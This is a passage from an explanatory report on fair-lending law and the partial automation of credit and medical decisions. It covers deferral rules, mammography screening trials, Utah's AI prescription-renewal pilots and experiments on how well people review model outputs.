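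The CFPB also worries that the test leads lenders to consider race when designing policies and deters them from trying new ones that might expand credit. Opponents object that its proposal gave no examples of lenders considering race this way. Joint optimisation comes close to being an example, since the program uses applicants' race during training, although the finished model doesn't need it as an input. FinRegLab reported in 2023 that some lenders avoided such tools for fear of violating the ban on disparate treatment.

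Critics of the rule have a stronger argument when they say that intent is hard to prove for an automated model. A training program has no intentions, so a regulator would have to look for intent in the developers' choices, and developers who never checked for proxies may not know that their model contains any. For this reason, FinRegLab had already suggested that disparate impact might be a more suitable framework for machine learning. The ban on disparate treatment offers little to an applicant harmed by an accidental proxy, though some supporters of the rule maintain that it protects consumers well enough.

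Courts will decide which reading of ECOA is correct. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that the law covers disparate impact and two have assumed so without deciding, but the agency says none of them analysed the text closely. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation, and individuals can still sue lenders under ECOA and argue that the CFPB is wrong.

Two groups of plaintiffs have also challenged the rule itself. The first group filed its case in Washington in May and includes the National Fair Housing Alliance and SolasAI, which sells software for reducing bias in credit models, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). SolasAI, whose tools were among those FinRegLab tested, has a commercial interest in lenders continuing to look for disparities. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback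 of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second case, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October. The rule remained in force in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

### What survives in housing and state law

The CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, so mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. The rule therefore changes federal law most for credit cards, car loans, student loans and small business loans.

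State laws may still cover disparate impact in credit. Greenberg Traurig gives New York and Illinois as examples of states whose courts and agencies have interpreted their laws to allow disparate impact claims. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. A nationwide lender may keep testing all its models, since it would otherwise need to separate its customers by state.

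These laws face legal challenges too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the lenders' association is asking a federal court to strike down the state's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits.

In an example of state enforcement before the federal rule changed, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, on 10 July 2025. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the allegations, which the settlement resolved without a trial. Earnest's model used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which, according to the state, led to worse approval rates and terms on one product for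 Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones. The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, which a model can learn to repeat.

Earnest also allegedly sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal and used a fixed rule to reject people automatically because of their immigration status. Comparing approval rates for Black and White applicants might not have exposed either practice.

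Earnest agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, to adopt written policies for its use of AI, and to report regularly to the state. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office rests on the state's consumer protection law, so Massachusetts may be able to bring similar cases despite the change to Regulation B. Dropping the college default rate may not have closed the gap between groups, because removing individual inputs did little to reduce disparities in FinRegLab's tests. Earnest would have to compare the revised model's results for each group to find out.

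## Automating some cases and sending the rest to people

In partial deployment, a lender or hospital lets a model decide some cases or steps and leaves the rest to people. The safety of this arrangement depends mostly on which cases the model decides, so someone has to write a rule for sorting them and check that the rule works.

### Forms of partial deployment

The most cautious form is a silent trial, in which the model scores real cases as they arrive but the people making decisions don't see the output. A hospital can run a sepsis model this way for several months and then compare its alerts with what happened to the patients. The trial may reveal practical faults, such as blood results that reach the model hours late, without putting anyone at risk. It can't show how nurses would respond to the alerts. Lenders similarly score applicants with a new model while the old one still makes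 the decisions. However, they learn about repayment only for applicants the old model approved.

In an advice-only deployment, a person sees the output and still makes every decision, like a radiologist who reads a scan with suspicious areas marked. Other forms give the model some decisions of its own:

| Form | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nothing | Everything, without seeing the output |
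| Advice only | Nothing | Everything, with the output in view |
| Automatic approval | Approvals | All refusals |
| Low-risk automation | Cases it rates as low risk | All other cases |
| Staged autonomy | More at each stage | Every case at first, later only a sample |

When a lender automates only approvals, an underwriter can still approve an applicant whom the model wrongly rates as risky, but nobody catches a loan that the model should have refused. IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina, also handles low-risk cases automatically. When it finds no sign of disease, the patient goes home until the next screening without an eye specialist looking at the photographs.

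Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. People would take an active part in decisions where the risk is medium or high, and would only monitor systems where it is low. The paper doesn't test this conceptual framework. The framework classifies whole uses of AI, but a single credit model or scan reader handles both easy and dangerous cases, so a lender or hospital also needs a way to sort individual cases.

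### A rule for choosing which cases to automate

In a partly automated system, coverage is the share of cases the model decides, and selective error is its error rate on those cases. Reducing coverage usually reduces selective error, because the least certain cases go to people first.

To choose between the two, the lender can use a deferral rule, which passes a case to a person when that is expected to cost less. The lender should automate a case when

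cost of an error × model's error probability < cost of an error × human error rate + cost of a review

Suppose an error costs a lender $1,000, a review costs $20, and human reviewers get 8% of cases wrong. Sending a case to a person then costs an average of 1,000 × 0.08 + 20 = $100, so the lender should automate a case whenever the model's error probability is below 10%. This threshold is higher than the human error rate because the lender also pays for every review.

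With 1,000 applications, the rule might work out like this:

| Model's error probability | Applications | Expected model errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 12 | Model |
| 8% | 200 | 16 | Model |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | Person |

Coverage is 80%, and selective error is 3.5% (28 of 800 cases). The reviewers get 16 of their 200 cases wrong, bringing the total to 44 errors. On all 1,000 cases, the model alone would have made 78 errors and the reviewers alone 80. The total cost, including reviews, is $48,000, compared with $78,000 for full automation and $100,000 for reviewing everything.

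These savings depend on reviewers being as accurate on the referred cases as they are on average, but those cases may be hard for people too. If reviewers got more than 23% of them wrong, the lender would do better to let the model decide them. The rule also needs a calibrated model, because it treats the model's stated error probabilities as accurate.

In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm rarely do equal harm. Suppose avoiding one missed cancer is worth 5,000 readings by a radiologist, and a radiologist would miss 15% of cancers. If we ignore false alarms, a hospital should leave a scan unread only when the chance that it contains a cancer is below about 1 in 4,250. Very roughly 1 in 150 women have breast cancer at screening, so the unread scans would have to be nearly 30 times less likely than average to contain a cancer.

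### Learning to defer

The rule above assumes the same human error rate for every case, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Suppose a model is wrong about 12% of self-employed applicants and 12% of applicants with short credit histories. Underwriters can read business accounts, so they get only 5% of the self-employed wrong. They get 15% of applicants with short histories wrong because there is little to read. Using the costs above, the average cost of a review is $70 for a self-employed applicant and $170 for one with a short history, compared with $120 for leaving either to the model. The lender should therefore refer only the self-employed, but a rule based on the model's confidence alone would treat both groups the same.

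Learning to defer solves this by training the model and the referral rule together. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed the approach in *Predict Responsibly*. In simplified form, the training program minimises the average of

(1 − *r*) × model's error + *r* × (reviewer's error + cost of review)

where *r* is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The model's mistakes on referred cases don't count, so training can concentrate on the cases that people find hard. This quantity is difficult to minimise directly because *r* jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a smoother substitute that leads to the best rule if there are enough data.

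The developer needs records of both the reviewers' decisions and the outcomes for the same cases. These records go out of date when experienced staff leave or the hospital buys new equipment. A lender with a dozen underwriters may also have too few cases to learn what each of them is good at.

### Breast screening

Some of the best evidence on automating only some cases comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), so 10,000 scans require 20,000 readings. The great majority of scans show no cancer. Suppose a program rates 7,000 of the 10,000 as low risk. If one radiologist reads each of these and two read each of the others, the total falls to 7,000 + 6,000 = 13,000 readings, a cut of 35%. If nobody reads the low-risk scans, it falls to 6,000, a cut of 70%, but a cancer among the 7,000 then goes unnoticed until it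 causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a mammography screening system in which at least one radiologist read every scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI program gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

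AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* gives the trial's earlier results, in which radiologists did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives. By the arithmetic above, a 44% cut means radiologists read nearly nine in ten scans only once.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the system is safe. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the system could still have led radiologists to overlook dangerous ones. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed these cancers or could not yet have found them. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports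 the results.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported screening would lead to appreciably more interval cancers, and it didn't. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the difference was only 11 cases (82 compared with 93), which is small enough to be due to chance. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, also based on small numbers. AuntMinnie's headline states the opposite of what the trial found.

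The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. However, any harmless cancers that screening found in the AI group also count towards it, so it may overstate the benefit to patients.

Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider adopting the system. Their trial is good evidence for replacing the second radiologist on most scans. It provides much less evidence about leaving scans unread, because no scans went unread in the trial. It also tested the scores and the marks together, so the researchers can't tell how much of the extra detection came from each. The trial used only one version of one company's program.

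PRAIM, a German study, was larger but not randomised. In *Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection in Population-Based Mammography Screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged scans that it confidently rated as normal. It also had a safety net, which alerted radiologists if they judged a scan normal that the software had rated as highly suspicious. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

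Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' statistical corrections missed. Several of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. Two radiologists still read every scan, however the software tagged it, so PRAIM tested the software as an adviser to radiologists rather than as automation.

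Much of the evidence on scans that no radiologist reads comes from simulations. In *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) used stored German scans and the original radiologists' decisions. Their program alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. They simulated a system in which the program decided only the scans it was confident about, whether normal or suspicious, and a radiologist decided the rest. The program handled 63% of the scans in an external dataset. Compared with a radiologist working alone, the combination raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. A model that is less accurate than a radiologist overall can therefore improve the results if it decides only the cases it classifies well.

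*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) presents CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that also takes account of where radiologists do well. CoDoC compares an existing program's risk scores and clinicians' opinions with the true diagnoses of past patients to learn at which scores the clinician is more likely to be right. It then refers new cases with those scores to a clinician, without analysing the scans itself. In a simulation with UK breast scans, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved the results for three of the five commercial programs tested.

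Simulations can't show how radiologists would behave if they no longer read the easy scans, because the recorded decisions come from ordinary working days. Leibig and colleagues also used cancers that screening had found, so their figures don't cover cancers that every radiologist missed.

### Score bands and second-look models

Score bands like those in FinRegLab's example are a form of partial deployment, in which underwriters see only the applicants in the middle band. Widening that band lowers coverage, the share of applications decided automatically, and gives underwriters more work.

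The middle band differs from the uncertain cases in the deferral rule. A calibrated model may correctly estimate that an applicant has a 12% chance of default, and an underwriter can improve on that estimate only by obtaining information the model didn't have, such as recent payslips. If she then refuses the applicant, the official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons in the notice to come from both the score and her own assessment.

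Lenders use second-look models to rescore applicants whom the main model has refused, often with extra data, and approve those whose second result is good enough. FinRegLab sees particular promise in combining machine learning with data such as bank account feeds to evaluate people who are hard to assess from credit records.

Suppose a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 280 of those 400 would have repaid. A second-look model approves 80 of the 400, of whom 72 repay and eight default. The other 208 people who would have repaid are still refused. No applicant loses an approval because of the second look, but its benefits may be uneven, because the model has less data on people who are paid in cash or keep little money in a bank account.

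### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged autonomy in medicine. In January 2026, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the system can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

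The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves her identity and photographs her prescription label or pill bottle. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. If it finds that guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

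Human review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement lists measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but the list sets no pass marks.

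Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

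The 97% agreement rate is biased in the system's favor because a second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent a second physician some of the renewals that the first had accepted. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review. Their agreement with the system also isn't evidence about patients' health, since a physician and the system can both overlook the same problem.

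The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians thought 31% of those escalations were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. But no one can tell from the first five months' results how accurate the system would be with the new settings.

After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. It also acknowledged that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of serious incidents is reassuring only about common harms. If one patient in 1,000 came to serious harm, there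 would be a 78% chance of no such case among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of none among the first 1,250.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued. That review addresses the concern about phase 1, but not about the later phases that it prepares for. The pilot was still in phase 1 after seven months.

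The American College of Physicians (ACP) raised the more basic objection that a renewal can be more complex than it looks, because a physician handling a refill request may notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. The system asks about such problems, but it depends on what the patient knows and reports. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records.

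The state has since changed its approach for other companies, and in October 2026 it approved a second refill pilot, run by August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the state added outside evaluators, better use of electronic health records, a stronger accountability system, and a formula for deciding which prescriptions are too risky. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state also dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list.

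Another October pilot lets Nolla Health's app issue first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 afterwards, then check at least 10% a month. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), to reach the next phase the app must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, meaning a reason the patient shouldn't get the drug at all. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews.

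Clear pass marks are an improvement, but whether a system passes depends on how the state calculates its score. Doctronic's system would fail a 95% test if the state used the first physicians' opinions and pass if it used the combined figure. The hard-stop test is also weak if few patients have a reason for a hard stop. If only five of the first 100 did, an app that missed a fifth of such patients would still pass about one time in three.

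### Where routing fails

A deferral rule based on the model's confidence can't catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. For example, the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk. A hospital that automated low-risk cases would have sent these patients home without asking a physician, while one that used the same model for advice would have given the physician a chance to object. Hospitals can reduce this danger by adding rules that don't depend on the score, such as sending every patient with asthma to a physician, but someone has to anticipate the need for each rule.

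Random checks on automated cases help with common errors but are much less useful for rare ones. A lender that checks 100 automated decisions a month can expect to find one error if the error rate is 1% and two if the rate doubles. It would need many months of checks to distinguish that increase from chance.

Applicants or economic conditions may also change after the lender sets its threshold. In the example with 1,000 applications, suppose a recession raises the model's true error rate in the second row from 8% to 12%, but the model's estimate stays at 8%. If the reviewers are as accurate as before, these 200 applications should now go to them, because each one costs an average of $120 with the model and $100 with a person, but under the rule they will still be automated. Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a new scanner or start screening younger patients, so they need to recheck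 the threshold on their own recent cases.

Lenders also can't fully check automatic refusals, because they don't learn which refused applicants would have repaid. This problem is worst for second-look models, because they score the people whose outcomes are missing. Some lenders use credit bureau data to see how refused applicants handled loans they got elsewhere, but many got none, and those who did may have been better risks than the rest.

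A lender can get direct evidence of whether refused applicants would repay by approving a few of them at random. Suppose it would normally refuse 10,000 people a year but lends to 200 of them. If 60 of the 200 default, the lender can estimate the default rate among all 10,000 as 30%, to within about six percentage points. Those defaults harm the borrowers as well as the lender.

Finally, sending uncertain cases to people can help some groups less than others. In this invented example, a model decides only the cases it is confident about:

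| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the model decides all cases | 54 (6%) | 40 (40%) | 94 (9.4%) |
| Cases the model is confident about | 700 | 40 | 740 |
| Errors in those cases | 14 (2%) | 20 (50%) | 34 (4.6%) |

The overall error rate falls by half, but the model's decisions for group B become less reliable. Members of group B also wait for a person to decide in 60% of cases, compared with 22% for group A.

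*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern in real data. The researchers tested models on five datasets of images and text. In one, a set of chest X-rays, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and the model could use the presence of a medical device as a shortcut. As the models abstained from more cases, average accuracy rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and in some groups accuracy fell. In the groups that did badly, the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, so the models were often confident and wrong.

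When the researchers instead trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. Before automating any decisions, a hospital or lender therefore needs to measure selective error for each group and change the model to fix any large differences, because a stricter confidence threshold may make them worse.

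## What happens when people review a model's output

An underwriter or clinician who reviews a model's output can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether review reduces errors depends on how often she does each and how often the model is wrong.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a model gives 10,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and people review them all. The reviewers correct 40% of the wrong outputs, which leaves 300 errors. They also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 285 errors. The total number of errors therefore rises from 500 to 585.

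Let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), or *c* / *f* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

The right-hand side of the second version is the number of right outputs for every wrong one, which is 19 in this example. The reviewers' ratio is 40/3, or about 13, so they introduce more errors than they correct. They would break even if they overturned only 2.1% of the right outputs, or if they corrected 57% of the wrong ones.

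The condition gets stricter as the model improves:

| Model's error rate | Right outputs per wrong one | Most right outputs that reviewers can overturn if they correct 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

A hospital that buys a better model but keeps the same reviewers could lose most of the benefit. If the model made 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and reviewers still corrected 40% of the errors but overturned 3% of the correct outputs, there would be 357 errors after review.

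When a reviewer overrides a yes-or-no output, she either removes an error or creates one, so review helps only if more than half of her overrides are right. In the example, the reviewers made 485 overrides, of which 200 (41%) were right.

Counting errors equally can be misleading, though. Review would cut total harm by more than a third if the model's 500 errors were all missed cancers, the 285 errors the reviewers added were all false alarms, and one missed cancer did as much harm as 20 false alarms. The result also depends on which cases people see. A lender might send the same reviewers only 1,000 uncertain applications, a quarter of which the model gets wrong. If the reviewers do as well on hard cases as on easy ones, they would remove 100 errors and add about 23.

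### Experiments across many tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

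People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments mostly tested human review.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

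| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, review is most useful while the reviewers are still better than the model, and a company that introduces review because its model outperforms its staff may find that it helps less than expected.

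These averages combine very different experiments, some with doctors and some with people recruited online, and their results varied widely. The participants also usually had no information that the AI lacked, unlike doctors on a hospital ward or lenders meeting a borrower.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier study's analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of them in that study. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

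### A biased model in lending and hiring

Policymakers often expect reviewers to catch discrimination as well as ordinary errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

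The researchers had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then used the results to train two kinds of model to recommend applicants for a job or a loan. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among their inputs, and strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left both out.

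Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third of the professionals worked without AI, a third with a fair model and a third with a generic one. The researchers told those with a model whether it took gender and nationality into account, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more money.

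Professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair model and turned into a bias against women with the generic model. The fair model didn't remove the bias against Italian applicants.

The professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But relying little on the advice didn't protect applicants from discrimination. A reviewer who rejects most of a model's advice can still pass on its bias if the advice shifts her decisions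 slightly in the same direction each time.

The experiment has limits. Bankers earned an average of only €4.40, no one received a real loan, and underwriters usually assess one application at a time instead of choosing between two. Still, the participants did similar work for a living and received an explicit warning that many reviewers of a commercial model would not get.

### What loan officers can add

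Field experiments with real lenders are more favourable to human judgement. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that sell goods to businesses on credit. A credit information company used a neural network to score the suppliers' customers and recommend how much credit to give each one. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended amount based on their own knowledge.

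Over the next two months, suppliers with the slider had a 13% larger reduction in late payments than those without it. The improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. Payment got worse for customers that many suppliers were competing to serve. Suppliers may have accepted this risk to win business, since their orders rose much more than the control group's.

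These results don't show what would happen if the model decided alone, because suppliers without the slider could also depart from its recommendations to some extent. The credit was short-term and interest-free, and one of the researchers served on the credit company's advisory board. The published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports that suppliers with the slider had larger declines in credit risk.

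Results from ordinary lending are similar. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 2024 data from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company had let its model decide every application for more than two years before bringing loan officers back in 2023. An officer now reads the model's recommendation, talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, and makes the final decision.

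The researchers estimate that the officers' changes made loans more profitable, on average, than the model's terms would have. The gain was larger when officers recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the borrower's family would help with repayments or why a lawsuit had occurred. It was smaller when officers came from the same town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and during the busiest hours of the day.

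Chen and colleagues compared only approved loans and had to estimate the profits the model would have made, so their average is less reliable than one from a randomised comparison. Higher profit for the lender also isn't necessarily better for borrowers, since it can come from a higher interest rate.

People do worse than the model when they have to process the same data. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for lenders that send difficult cases to underwriters. A case may be difficult because the file is complicated, which favours the algorithm, or because important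 information is missing, which favours a person who can ask for it.

Overrides also have to be selective. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan applications that varied how much information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), an interview with Lu, attributes the gain to a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections and says that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

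Evaluators who could see the algorithm's reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. They were most successful when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict one another. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant rise in risky approvals. In the formula above, they raised *c* without raising *f* much.

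### Clinicians who see a wrong output

In medicine, researchers have often tested review by giving clinicians wrong outputs. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

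| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group, which had only five radiologists, misread more than half of the images that the system had labelled wrongly. The study took place outside normal clinical work, and the system's 30% error rate was much higher than a hospital should accept from a real product. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so they might miss an even larger share of the mistakes made by a system that is nearly always right.

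Explanations could in principle help clinicians recognise a bad output. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 US hospital clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw some outputs from a standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a saliency map shown as a heat map over the X-ray.

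| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps made no statistically significant difference to the harm from the biased model, even when they highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Most of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased. If the effects were the same in practice, a model without heat maps would do more harm than good once its outputs were biased for about a fifth of patients, because a biased output does roughly four times as much harm as an unbiased one does good. But the clinicians were making hypothetical decisions in an online survey, and they couldn't examine the patients or order more tests.

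Clinicians can also give a good model too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 180 radiologists assess stored chest X-rays and varied whether they saw a model's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the model was confident and fell when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the model didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

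The researchers found that radiologists gave their own reading too much weight relative to the model's and wrongly treated the two readings as independent. If a radiologist and a model both base their readings on the same ambiguous shadow, the model's agreement adds little evidence, but many radiologists counted it as a second opinion. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the model or a radiologist than to both. However, the radiologists were reading stored cases for an experiment, and radiologists who used one system for years might learn when to trust it.

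### Doctors using language models

A language model's advice is harder to review than a score, because one answer can contain both correct and incorrect statements. In an early trial with GPT-4, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with the model scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model therefore had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. However, a written case leaves out much of what a physician does with a patient.

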